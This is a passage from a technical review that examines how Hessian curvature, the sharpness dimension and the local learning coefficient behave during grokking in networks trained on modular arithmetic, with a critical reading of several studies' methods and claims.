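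Comparing only estimates made with the same settings, and trusting their order more than their values, is common and sensible, but even the order can depend on γ. For a basin with one eigenvalue of 10 and a basin with three eigenvalues of 0.01, again with nβ = 1,000, the exact values are 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates at γ = 1 are 0.50 and 1.36, which is the right order, but at γ = 100 they are 0.50 and 0.14, which is the reverse. A curve that keeps its shape over a range of γ is therefore much better evidence than a curve from a single setting.

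The LLC's most awkward weakness as a marker of learning phases is that it is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of a transition is usually not at one. In the single-weight classifier, the loss at margin 2 is about 0.127 and still falls as the margin grows. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the sampler drifts towards a margin of nearly 6, where the loss is below 0.004, and the LLC estimate is about −120. Raising γ to 1,000 holds the weight closer to its starting point, but the estimate is still about −12. In a large network, positive contributions from many other directions could hide a negative term like this. The LLC curve would then look normal, but a dip in it might reflect how steeply the loss was falling instead of a change in degeneracy.

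Networks trained with weight decay have a mild form of the same problem even after they settle, because the gradient of the loss then balances the decay instead of being zero. When Lau and colleagues varied the strength of such a penalty, they left it out of the loss they sampled. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless obtained stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough spring, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* also reports sensible values away from minima. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the method works there, and they suggest that it may be measuring the LLC of some other, still unidentified function that does have a critical point at the current weights.

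## Modular arithmetic: curvature followed from memorization to generalization

Grokking on modular arithmetic needs only a small network and a few thousand examples, so researchers can compute Hessian eigenvalues at many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) between memorization and generalization. Several groups have done this. Most observed training without intervening in it, so their results can show whether changes in curvature coincide with generalization or predict it, but not whether they cause it.

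### The largest and smallest eigenvalues

Notsawo and colleagues made an early attempt to follow curvature from memorization to generalization in their 2023 paper on forecasting grokking from oscillations of the loss. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, excluding the input-symbol embeddings, on addition modulo 97 and on composing permutations of five objects. They used the AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. In one run on half of the addition examples, the network fitted its training data in under 300 steps and reached full held-out accuracy after about 7,000.

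For most of training, the smallest eigenvalue stayed near zero while the largest was large, so their ratio, the condition number, was very high. The researchers suggested this might explain the delay in generalization. They pictured the network in a valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Gradient descent bounces between the walls and creeps along the floor, so it takes a long time to reach the solution that generalizes.

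A high condition number does not distinguish the memorizing solution from the generalizing one, however. Training on 30% of the table gives at most about 2,800 examples. Each adds at most 96 nonzero eigenvalues to the G part of the Hessian, one fewer than the number of possible answers, for a total of at most about 271,000. The network has 400,000 weights, so once the training errors are small and G dominates, well over 100,000 eigenvalues must be close to zero in either solution. The valley is also a weak explanation for this optimizer, since Notsawo and colleagues concede that adaptive methods like AdamW cope with badly conditioned curvature.

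At certain moments, the smallest eigenvalue did turn negative, the loss jumped and came back down, and the weights moved abruptly. These episodes resemble what Thilak and colleagues named slingshots in 2022, cycles in which training alternates between a stable and an unstable regime. Thilak's group reported that grokking happened almost only at the onset of slingshots. But Notsawo and colleagues saw the disturbances on many datasets, from the earliest phase of training until after the network had generalized. So a negative eigenvalue marks a slingshot, and most slingshots do not coincide with generalization.

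Their forecast from the first 400 steps has only a loose connection to the Hessian. They start from gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow the loss changes at a rate of −‖g‖², where g is the gradient. The second derivative of the loss over time is 2gᵀHg, where H is the Hessian, so how sharply the loss curve bends depends on the curvature along the gradient. But −‖g‖² is never positive, so the loss can only fall, and oscillation requires finite steps or momentum. The strength of the oscillation is best read as an easily computed statistic of the loss curve. Stronger oscillations are also not enough to cause grokking, since large learning rates produced them without producing grokking.

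Along a straight line through the weights just after grokking, the training loss had two minima, and only one of them was also a minimum of the held-out loss. Notsawo and colleagues warn against reading too much into such slices, since the weight space has hundreds of thousands of dimensions. They also found that two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variance of the weights during training. Xu (2026) later studied such low-dimensional paths, and the curvature across them, in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*.

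### Weight decay, added noise and an unstable loss

In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2024 workshop paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on several arithmetic tasks. High weight decay was essential for grokking in their experiments, but the training loss oscillated strongly. To reduce the oscillations, they added random Gaussian noise to the weights during training. Such noise raises the average loss roughly in proportion to the Hessian trace, so training with it amounts to penalizing the trace.

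Noise and high weight decay together smoothed the training loss and, on seven arithmetic tasks, shortened the grokking stage by at least 50% compared with existing methods. This is evidence against the idea that the oscillations drive grokking, since smoothing them out should then have delayed generalization. Early oscillations may still predict grokking even if they don't cause it, and Zhang and colleagues smoothed the loss during the grokking stage, not earlier in training when the forecast is made.

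Whether the speed-up came from lower curvature is harder to decide, and the two-weight network shows why. Add independent noise of variance σ² to both a and b, and average the loss ½(ab − 1)² over the noise. The result is exactly

½(ab − 1)² + ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴

The last term is a constant, and the middle one is a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In this network, penalizing the curvature with noise is therefore the same as penalizing the weight norm. A transformer is more complicated, and with cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to many possible answers) the trace also depends on the model's confidence. Still, adding noise to a run that already has high weight decay may partly work as more weight decay. A cleaner test would compare runs with and without noise at matched weight norms. Later experiments with sharpness-aware minimization have the same problem.

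Zhang and colleagues also used a Hessian-based measure to estimate the generalization error, and found the estimates non-vacuous. An estimate is vacuous if it exceeds the largest possible error, such as an error rate of 130% on new examples. Non-vacuous estimates are an achievement because many theoretical estimates for neural networks are vacuous. To mark grokking, though, the estimate would have to stay high through the plateau and drop at about the time held-out accuracy rises. Their abstract doesn't report whether this happened.

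Weight decay is essential for grokking in some set-ups but not in others. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in a run without weight decay. The loss measured with the key frequencies removed did not rise either, which suggests that the generalizing circuit never formed. Notsawo and colleagues found that generalization was most common at small learning rates and small weight decays in the grid of settings they tried. The two studies used different ranges of weight decay, so the results need not conflict. But a curvature curve measured at one weight decay may not carry over to another.

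### A dimension computed from the whole spectrum

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, question whether curvature at a single point is the right measure. With a fixed learning rate η, sharpness often hovers around 2/η or exceeds it, and the weights never settle but keep moving within a bounded set called an attractor. Tuci and colleagues define a sharpness dimension that gives an upper limit on the size of this set. Computing it takes four steps.

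1. For every Hessian eigenvalue h, compute |1 − ηh|. If two copies of a network start a tiny distance apart along the corresponding eigenvector, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by this factor. The copies move apart if h is negative or above 2/η, and closer together if h lies between 0 and 2/η.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each factor and sort the results from largest to smallest. The full definition uses the largest value found on the attractor at each rank and averages over the random batches of training data.
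3. Add up the logarithms in that order for as long as the total does not fall below zero. Call the number of terms j.
4. Divide this total by the absolute value of the next logarithm, and add the result to j.

The sum of the first j logarithms is the rate at which training expands or shrinks the volume of a small j-dimensional block of weights. The dimension lies between j and j + 1 when a j-dimensional block keeps its volume or grows but a (j + 1)-dimensional block shrinks. Physicists use a similar formula for chaotic systems.

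The result depends on both the stretching in the sharpest direction and the shrinking in all the others, so sharpness alone cannot determine it. The table shows two hypothetical networks with four weights each and a learning rate of 0.1, so directions with an eigenvalue above 20 are unstable.

| Hessian eigenvalues | Sharpness | Trace | Sorted logarithms | Sharpness dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
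| 25, 5, 2, 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 0.405, −0.051, −0.223, −0.693 | 3.19 |
| 25, 4, 3, 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 | 0.405, −0.051, −0.357, −0.511 | 2.99 |

The two networks have the same sharpness and trace but different dimensions. In the first network, the first three logarithms sum to 0.131, and adding the fourth makes the total negative. In the second, the total becomes negative when the third is added.

A direction with zero curvature has a factor of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so it leaves the total unchanged and adds 1 to the sharpness dimension. For example, a fifth weight with no effect on the loss would raise the first network's dimension to 4.19. Such a direction adds 0 to the LLC. If a flat direction becomes curved during training, the LLC rises, while the sharpness dimension stays the same or falls. Both quantities are supposed to be lower for networks that generalize better, so the same change can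 indicate worse generalization by the LLC and better generalization by the sharpness dimension.

Tuci and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, an upper bound on the largest gap between training loss and expected loss on new data anywhere on the attractor. The bound's main term is 2B√(4D·log(1/δ)/n), where D is the sharpness dimension, n the number of training examples, B the largest possible loss and δ a small distance that sets how finely the proof covers the attractor. For 40% of the addition table modulo 97, n is about 3,764. At δ = 0.01, the main term is below B only if D is below about 51. A network with many eigenvalues near zero will probably exceed that, so the practical case for the measure depends on how well it correlates with generalization.

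### How the sharpness dimension behaves during grokking

In their main grokking experiment, Tuci and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 32 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. They trained it for 20,000 epochs using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. They repeated the experiment with different learning rates, weight decays and seeds, and also with a three-layer network trained without momentum. At 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, they computed the sharpness dimension, the largest logarithm alone, the ordinary sharpness, the trace, and a measure based on the path of the weights.

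Training accuracy reached 100% early, and held-out accuracy kept rising long afterwards. The sharpness dimension correlated with the gap between the two about as well as, or better than, the trace, the sharpness and the path-based measure. The trace and the sharpness were less stable and did worse in one configuration. The largest logarithm alone did worse than the dimension in every case but one. According to Tuci and colleagues, the transition from memorization to generalization coincides with changes in the structure of the Hessian spectrum.

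That claim is about two changes happening at the same time, but it rests on rank correlation, which is a weak test of timing. Rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities put pairs of checkpoints in the same order. After memorization, the generalization gap in a run that groks mostly shrinks, so any quantity that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with it, including the epoch number. A curve that bends thousands of epochs too early can score nearly as well as one that bends at the right moment. The checkpoints are also 200 epochs apart, which hides any shorter lead. Held-out accuracy rose in all the plotted runs, so the comparison has no controls that only memorized.

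Another problem is that the theorem describes the set on which the weights move in the long run, whereas grokking happens before they reach it. A dimension computed during the transition is a property of the current Hessian, and the theorem's guarantee need not apply to it, much as the LLC is not well defined away from a minimum. The matrix I − ηH also leaves out weight decay and momentum, because it describes plain gradient descent. Momentum β raises the stability limit for the sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η.

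Experiments on finished networks give better support for using the whole spectrum. Tuci and colleagues trained a network with 12,960 weights to recognize handwritten digits, at 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The largest logarithm had a weak negative correlation with the generalization gap, while the dimension computed from the exact spectrum had the strongest positive correlation of all the measures. For GPT-2 trained from scratch with AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss, so sharpness alone would have ranked the networks in the wrong order.

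### Relative flatness on addition modulo 37

*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) reports a more detailed order of events. Its main statistic, the magnitude potential ratio, compares how closely a network's output for one example is surrounded by outputs for examples with the same answer with how closely it is surrounded by outputs for all examples. This ratio does not measure curvature, but the paper also plots relative flatness and the weight norm on the same time axis.

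The task was addition modulo 37, with 703 pairs (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 once), 70% of them for training. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units and no biases. Training used squared-error loss and 210,000 steps of plain gradient descent on the full training set, with learning rate 1 and weight decay 0.0001.

The weight norm started to fall first. Slightly later, the ratio for the training examples began to rise, and both changes came before the jump in held-out accuracy. The ratio for the held-out examples rose with the jump. The losses fell gradually, with no break at the transition. Once held-out accuracy approached 100%, the ratios, the losses and the weight norm all levelled off together. Torkamani and colleagues mark when each of these changes began, but not when relative flatness changed, so their account does not place curvature in the sequence. The bands around their curves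 show the spread across examples within a run, not how the order of events varies between seeds.

With squared-error loss, one can work out what relative flatness measures in a network like this. Let V be the output weights and u the activations of the hidden units, so that the output is Vu. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights of one output is the average of uuᵀ over the training examples, and its trace is the average of ‖u‖². Relative flatness is then, up to a constant factor,

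‖V‖² × (average of ‖u‖²)

This expression depends only on the size of the output weights and the activations, not on the errors or the correct answers. If both layers of this network shrank by 10%, it would fall by about 34%. To shrink, the network has to learn to produce the same outputs with smaller weights, which the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking predicts will happen at the transition. We would therefore expect relative flatness to fall on this task because of the weight norm, so a fall would add little evidence that curvature plays a separate role.

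It is also somewhat unclear what the plotted curve shows. Torkamani and colleagues computed relative flatness for another dataset with an upper bound that holds for cross-entropy loss, but the modulo-37 network used squared error, so that bound may not apply to it.

The other dataset contains 240 points in the plane, in three clusters. A small network trained on it with cross-entropy and no weight decay had nearly perfect held-out accuracy throughout. From about epoch 250, the magnitude potential ratio became more uneven across held-out points, which Torkamani and colleagues interpreted as overfitting. Relative flatness fell as the network fitted the data and kept falling afterwards. Growing confidence would produce this decline, but a reader who saw only that curve would have taken it for steady improvement.

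### Learning while the training loss stays level

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that a network can keep learning while its training loss barely changes. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on addition modulo 31, in 20 runs with fresh starting weights and training sets. Before these runs, they fixed a window from step 4,500 to step 12,000. Within the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its highest training loss was between 6.33% and 7.81% above its lowest. Held-out accuracy meanwhile rose from zero to over 90%.

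The researchers measured the loss and the features but not the curvature. One measure of the features was the share of hidden-unit activity that depends only on the sum a + b, which rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The other was the accuracy of a new output layer, fitted to the current hidden units using only the training pairs and never installed in the network. This layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the hidden units were good enough for generalization well before the network's own output layer made use of them. A curvature change between these two points could come from changes in the features or from the output layer learning to use them, and comparing it with held-out accuracy alone would not show which.

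This can happen because the loss also measures confidence. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove an extreme case for specially constructed starting weights and primes p of at least 101. The network classifies every training pair correctly throughout, while its loss stays within 0.0201 of log p, the loss of a network that gives all answers equal probability. The typical probability it assigns to the correct answer is therefore only about 1.02/p, compared with 1/p for random guessing, even as held-out accuracy rises from zero to one.

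Their training method is unusual, and the result may depend on it. Before applying weight decay, they rescale every step to the same length, however small the gradient is. The weights can therefore keep moving at full speed while the loss is level, which plain gradient descent does not allow. The phenomenon also appeared in a different kind of network, a one-block transformer trained with the same kind of steps, where the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%.

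These runs would also be good for studying curvature. The training loss hardly changes within the window, so most of the confound from growing confidence is absent.

### Collapse long after grokking

Most experiments stop soon after held-out accuracy peaks. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained past that point in two standard set-ups, a transformer on modular addition and a three-layer network on a subset of a handwritten-digit dataset. In both, held-out accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. The digit network, trained without weight decay, reached its peak held-out accuracy at around one million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million. They describe the collapse as a return to chance, although chance on ten digits would be 10%. Unlike ungrokking, the collapse happened on the original training set.

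Prakash and Martin detected the collapse from the weight matrices alone. They randomly shuffled the entries of a layer's matrix and computed the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix times its transpose. For random entries of ordinary size, these eigenvalues form a bulk with a predictable edge. An eigenvalue far beyond the edge, which they call a correlation trap, points to abnormal entries whose effect remains after shuffling. The number of traps increased as held-out accuracy fell. The large eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrices follow a power law, and its exponent provided a second signal. In the digit network, the average exponent was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 after the collapse.

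These eigenvalues are computed from the weights, not from the loss. For comparison, Prakash and Martin also tested the weight norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and a measure of circuit complexity. All four tracked grokking but did not detect the collapse. None of them is a Hessian measure, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharpness or the trace would have done better.

Abnormally large weights could make the collapsed network sharper than the one that generalized. But with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, growing confidence could keep shrinking the Hessian over millions of steps, making the collapsed network look flatter instead. In the digit network, weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the fall in accuracy, so a curvature test would need runs with and without it.

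## Two-layer networks on modular addition: Hessian trace and LLC on the same runs

The modular-arithmetic experiments described so far measured curvature but not degeneracy. Cullen and colleagues, who interpret grokking as a move between two solutions with different LLCs, tracked both the Hessian trace and the LLC during the same training runs, so the two curves can be compared at each checkpoint.

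### The network and the runs

The task is addition modulo 53, which has 2,809 pairs of numbers. The network receives each pair as a list of 106 entries, all zero except for two ones that mark the two numbers. Each of the 1,024 hidden units adds the two weights selected by those ones and squares the sum. Each of the 53 outputs, one for every possible answer, is a weighted sum of the hidden units. There are no biases, so the network has 1,024 × (106 + 53) = 162,816 weights.

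Squaring suits this task because it can produce a term that depends only on a + b. Suppose a unit's weights for the numbers a and b are cos θₐ and cos θ_b, where the angles are proportional to a and b with the same constant. The square of their sum contains the product 2 cos θₐ cos θ_b, which equals cos(θₐ + θ_b) + cos(θₐ − θ_b). The first term depends only on a + b, and the output layer can combine many units so that the other terms cancel.

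Cullen and colleagues trained with squared error, which rules out the confound from growing confidence. They subtracted each output's average error over the training pairs, so that learning a constant would not lower the loss. In the baseline set-up, the training set was 40% of the pairs (about 1,120), in batches of 128. They trained for 100,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.00001 and saved the weights every 100 epochs.

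They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. At each checkpoint they estimated the trace with Hutchinson's method, using 100 random vectors. If no eigenvalue is negative, the standard error is at most about 14% of the trace, and it is much smaller when the trace is spread over many eigenvalues. For the LLC they ran three sampling chains from each checkpoint, discarded the first 100 steps of each and kept 600. The step size was 0.0001, the spring strength γ was 5, and nβ was 30. Watanabe's setting of β = 1/log n would have given an nβ of about 160, so these chains reached higher losses than they would have with his β.

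### Two curves that fall together and then separate

The LLC and the Hessian trace both peaked before held-out accuracy rose, then fell as the network generalized. After accuracy levelled off near its maximum, the LLC kept falling but the trace rose.

Cullen and colleagues explain the LLC curve with the free energy. Early in training, the optimizer mostly lowers the training loss. Once the loss is close to its minimum, they argue, local geometry matters more, and the noise in training favors regions with a lower LLC, which take up more volume. They interpret a falling trace similarly, as movement towards broader and less curved basins. They describe the trace as only a proxy for average curvature, so under their account the two curves need not agree everywhere.

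The formula for the LLC estimate in a quadratic basin shows how the curves could separate. With γ = 5 and nβ = 30, an eigenvalue of about 0.17 contributes half of the maximum of 1/2. An eigenvalue far above 0.17 contributes nearly 1/2 whatever its size, and one far below contributes about three times its own value. The trace can therefore rise while the estimate falls if a few large eigenvalues grow and many small ones shrink. Here are two made-up spectra:

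| Hessian eigenvalues | Trace | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| one of 10, a hundred of 0.1 | 20 | 19.2 |
| one of 20, a hundred of 0.05 | 25 | 12.0 |

These estimates assume that the sampler has time to settle. In a direction with no curvature, the spring alone needs about 2,000 steps to bring the weights to their final spread, but each chain had only 700. Allowing for this lowers the two estimates to about 5.5 and 3.1 without changing their order.

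When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on one trained network, the LLC estimates changed by orders of magnitude, with a log-linear relationship between the estimate and γ. Some dependence on γ is expected, because a large γ turns the estimate into a rescaled trace. An estimate entirely in this regime could not fall while the trace rose, so the late separation of the two curves is mild evidence that the LLC curve contains information the trace lacks. The joint fall during generalization gives no such evidence, because a rescaled trace would have fallen too.

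The large eigenvalues may grow after the network generalizes because fewer units end up producing the same output. Take a quadratic network with one input, fixed at 1, and one output, which should be 2. Eight units can each supply 0.25, with an output weight of 0.5 and a squared input weight of 0.5, or one unit can supply 2, with an output weight of 1 and a squared input weight of 2. The sum of squared weights is 6 with eight units and 3 with one, so weight decay favors the single unit. But the Hessian trace is 6 with eight units and 12 with one. Weight decay can thus raise the trace of a quadratic network while shrinking its weights. In a larger network, each unit that drops out could also lower the LLC. Counting the active units at each checkpoint would test this explanation.

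### What the peak can and cannot predict

The LLC peaked before test accuracy rose, and with 100 seeds this order is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But the peak may only mark the end of fitting, because the LLC estimate is too low away from a minimum and rises as the errors shrink. We would expect a peak at that point whenever a network fits its training data before it generalizes. Using the peak to forecast generalization would also require LLC curves from runs that never generalize.

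Cullen and colleagues also trained a transformer on the same arithmetic task, and it generalized without grokking. Its LLC curve still correlated with its error on held-out pairs. The LLC can therefore track held-out error even when memorization and generalization are not separate phases. This makes it useful for monitoring but less specific to grokking.

Cullen and colleagues measure the severity of grokking by averaging the gap between training and held-out accuracy over all epochs. For example, a network that fits its training data at once but generalizes only 40% of the way through training scores about 0.4. Higher learning rates gave lower scores and lower LLC peaks. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a larger learning rate steers training away from sharp, high-LLC regions, but they call this an interpretation, not a derivation. The learning rate may instead affect the two quantities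 separately. The scaling law of Pracher and colleagues predicts shorter delays at higher learning rates without using the LLC. Cullen and colleagues also set the score to zero for any run that ends below 95% held-out accuracy, so a network that never generalizes gets the same score as one that generalizes immediately.

### Do the formulas put the two solutions in the right order?

The competing-basins account holds only if the memorizing solution has a higher LLC than the generalizing one. Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for the LLC of each solution.

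For the memorizing phase, they assume that the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values while the output layer fits the data. The hidden units then act as fixed features. With squared error, the loss is exactly quadratic in the output weights, so the LLC is half the Hessian's rank. Each of the p outputs has one quadratic direction for every independent feature, which gives

λ = ½ · p · min(l, K)

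where K is the number of hidden units and l is the dimension of the space that the random features can span. They bound l between 2p − 1 and p(2p − 1). At p = 53 and K = 1,024, the LLC therefore lies between about 2,783 and 27,136.

The upper end is the right one for this task. Suppose one hidden unit has weight 1 for the first number i, weight 1 for the second number j, and weight 0 for all others, and a second unit differs only in having weight −1 for j. The first unit's square minus the second's is 4 for the pair (i, j) and 0 for every other pair. Squared features can therefore produce any table of values, so l is 2,809, the number of pairs. The 1,024 random features are then independent, and the LLC is 27,136, half the number of output weights.

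For the later phase, in which the hidden weights learn useful features, the formula is

λ = ½ · K_eff · (3p − 1)

The effective width K_eff is the number of hidden units with at least one nonzero output weight. At p = 53, each active unit contributes 79.

| Solution at p = 53, K = 1,024 | LLC |
|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Feature learning, all 1,024 units active | 80,896 |
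| Feature learning, 343 units active | 27,097 |

With all units active, the formulas give the generalizing network an LLC about three times as high as the memorizing one, which is the wrong order. The LLC falls on the way to generalization only if the effective width is 343 or less, about a third of the network's width. Measured against the lower bound, the effective width would have to be 35 or less.

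Cullen and colleagues argue that only some of the units typically carry a structured solution and that the rest do not contribute. They trained networks of several widths, all of which eventually generalized, and found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the width. They conclude that a wide network is not simply a small one with spare units added. This result rules out a generalizing circuit of fixed size. It is equally compatible with a fixed fraction of the units being active, such as a quarter, and with all of them being active, in which case the formulas predict a rise.

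The scaling results cannot settle the matter, because both formulas are linear in the width and in p if the memorizing value is ½pK. The slopes differ, at 79 per unit for feature learning and 26.5 for memorization, but using them requires trusting the absolute values of the estimates. Cullen and colleagues advise against this because those values depend strongly on the sampler.

The comparison is also flawed because the memorizing value leaves out all 108,544 hidden weights. The approximation holds these weights fixed, but the sampler moves them in the real network. Counted the same way as the later solution, a memorizing network with all its units active would have the same value, 80,896. The derivation also assumes that the fitted output layer gets the whole table right, which is not true of a network that has only memorized its training pairs.

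Inactive units can also add to the LLC. Suppose a unit's output weights are all zero but its incoming weights are not. Changing any of the 53 output weights then changes the predictions, so the unit can add up to 26.5 to the LLC, the same as its share of the memorizing value. If all inactive units were like this, the later solution would generically have the higher LLC at any effective width. Weight decay should also shrink the incoming weights, so the actual LLC depends on how far they have shrunk.

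Finally, the published curves come from the training loss, which depends on the weights only through 53 outputs for each of about 1,120 pairs, or roughly 59,500 numbers. In the smooth case the formulas cover, the LLC is half the Hessian's rank, so for this loss it is at most about 29,800. The figure of 80,896 therefore cannot describe what the sampler measured. None of this contradicts the measured fall in the LLC, but it means the formulas do not yet explain it.

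### Earlier measurements on modular addition

In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) reported a clearer contrast between memorizing and generalizing. For a hackathon on singular learning theory, they estimated the LLC of fully trained networks with one hidden layer of about 500 to 8,000 neurons, averaging five experiments for each prime p. The estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to p, at about 8p. Their theory gave a minimum of 4p for a single circuit, and they suggested that the networks behaved as though at least two circuits were needed.

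As a control, they trained the same architecture on a random table of answers whose only regularity was a + b = b + a, so the network had to memorize it. The estimate grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, it almost equalled the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25 that is about 500 before the offset, compared with about 200 for a network that has learned addition. The quadratic fit was worse for larger tables, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorize them well.

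This is good evidence that generalizing solutions have a lower LLC than memorizing ones, at least for this architecture. It is stronger evidence than the formulas of Cullen and colleagues because it comes from measuring both kinds of network in the same way. But the memorizing networks learned a different task, so it does not show how the LLC changes within a single run as the network goes from one solution to the other.

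Panickssery and Vaintrob also compared networks that had learned different numbers of circuits. For p = 53, the number ranged from four to seven, but the LLC estimates stayed within about 10% of one another. According to them, a count based on Hessian eigenvalues would instead be zero or grow with each extra circuit. If so, the LLC is the better measure for comparing networks that solve the task with different amounts of redundancy.

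Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks had only slightly higher LLC estimates, while Cullen and colleagues found that the estimates grew in proportion to width. At p = 53, an LLC of 8p is 424, equivalent to about five active units in the quadratic network. The two studies differ in architecture, the share of pairs used for training (80% and 40%), and sampler settings, any of which could explain the disagreement. Running both networks through the same sampler would be useful.

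Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training, when the weights are not at a minimum. To keep the sampler from simply moving to lower loss, they restricted it to directions orthogonal to the gradient at the starting checkpoint, along which the loss has zero slope at that point. The resulting LLC curve closely followed the held-out loss, although the sampler used only training data. The restriction only partly solves the problem, because the weights can still move to lower loss along a direction of negative curvature, and the gradient changes as soon as they move. They describe these estimates as an ad hoc extension that is sensitive to its settings, though consistent across runs when the settings are fixed.

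A reader who commented on *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* doubted that the LLC curve showed a transition. Held-out loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but the reader could not find the start of generalization in the LLC curve. The LLC did start to climb more steeply, but the falling training loss could explain that. The objection is hard to answer with these runs because the networks generalized while they were still fitting the training data. The runs of Cullen and colleagues separate fitting from generalization, so the fall in the LLC is harder to attribute to fitting, but the rise to the peak could still reflect it.

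Cullen and colleagues make their estimates with devinterp, a software package by van Wingerden and others. Its grokking example repeats this kind of measurement, and the estimated LLC again closely tracks the held-out loss. This result is appealing partly because Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n after n examples. Like the free-energy formula, though, his theorem does not describe gradient training. The weight norm in the devinterp example also appears to follow nearly the same curve as the LLC, although this does not hold in more complex networks. A run that controls for norm is therefore as necessary for the LLC as for the trace.

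### Two basins or a slow drift

The free-energy account compares two end states and describes a sudden switch between them. In physics, such a switch is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water, and the system has to pass through rare intermediate states to complete it. Notsawo and colleagues described grokking similarly, with a "perturbed valley of bad solutions" separating memorization from generalization.

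Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, tested whether an entropy barrier separates memorization from generalization. They treat the weights as the moving parts of a physical system and the training loss as its energy, then estimate the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and held-out accuracy. If there were a barrier, this volume would shrink at intermediate accuracies, and weights moving at random would rarely get through. They found no such barrier in transformers trained on arithmetic tasks. Generalizing solutions had much higher entropy than memorizing ones, meaning that they fill far more of the weight space.

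They compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, stuck in a disordered state, and generalization to the slow relaxation of that glass towards a more stable state. On this view, nothing blocks the move to the more stable state, and the delay arises because the weights move slowly. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) similarly describes training with AdamW as staying for a long time in a low-entropy region that generalizes poorly, even though the move to high-entropy states is accessible and statistically favored.

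Both accounts expect a learner that samples weights in proportion to volume to end up generalizing. A lower LLC means that more weights near a solution have low loss, and Zhang, Shang and colleagues find that generalizing weights take up more volume overall. The accounts disagree about what lies between the solutions. The free energy depends only on the loss, the LLC and the multiplicity at each solution, so neither the free energy nor a difference in LLC can show whether a barrier separates them.

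The quadratic network's size gives some reason to doubt that its memorizing and generalizing solutions sit in two separate wells. The network has 162,816 weights and about 59,500 training outputs to match, so wherever it fits the training data exactly, it can typically move in at least 103,000 directions without losing the fit. The two solutions could then be regions of one connected surface. The exact LLC is constant on any smooth stretch of such a surface, so a real difference would have to come from special points, for example where many units have died. Notsawo and colleagues saw two separate minima in a slice through weight space, but this does not rule out a connected surface, because a path outside the slice could join them.

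The absence of an entropy barrier is also limited evidence, because it concerns the volume of weights available, and an optimizer following one path may still have to cross a barrier. The experiments used transformers, so the result may not carry over to quadratic networks with squared error.

A measure between the LLC and the global volume of low-loss weights would help. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) describes Bae and Jeong's work on local entropy, the volume of low-loss weights at each distance from a reference solution. At short distances this resembles what the LLC describes, and at long distances it approaches the global volume. Bae and Jeong did not study grokking, and the paper does not measure local entropy. It also describes an experiment that disturbed networks during the plateau. Disturbances of different sizes shifted the time of generalization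 in a consistent order, and the barriers in held-out loss between disturbed and undisturbed checkpoints shrank towards zero. This suggests the runs ended up in a connected region, but does not show that the region includes the memorizing solution.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that removes the grokking delay and finds generalizing solutions with a large weight norm. If the LLC of these solutions were as low as that of ordinary grokked networks, shrinking weights could not fully explain the fall in LLC that Cullen and colleagues measured. If it were high, the fall would look more like a by-product of weight decay.

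## Small transformers: stages found by the LLC and missed by the Hessian

In the quadratic network, the LLC and the Hessian trace fell together as the network generalized and separated afterwards. A transformer that learns from a stream of fresh text goes through several changes instead of one jump from memorizing to generalizing. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, divides the training of two small transformers into stages using the LLC curve alone. It also tracks the Hessian trace and the largest eigenvalues for one of them. The reason for expecting stages in an LLC curve came from a much smaller network.

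### Polygons in a network with 18 weights

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, from 2023, studies one with six inputs and a middle layer of two units. Each input has one bias and two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, so the network has 18 parameters. Only one input is nonzero in each training example. To reproduce it, the network must keep the arrows apart, and in typical solutions they point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth has length zero, so the network ignores that input. In the hexagon solution, all six arrows point to corners.

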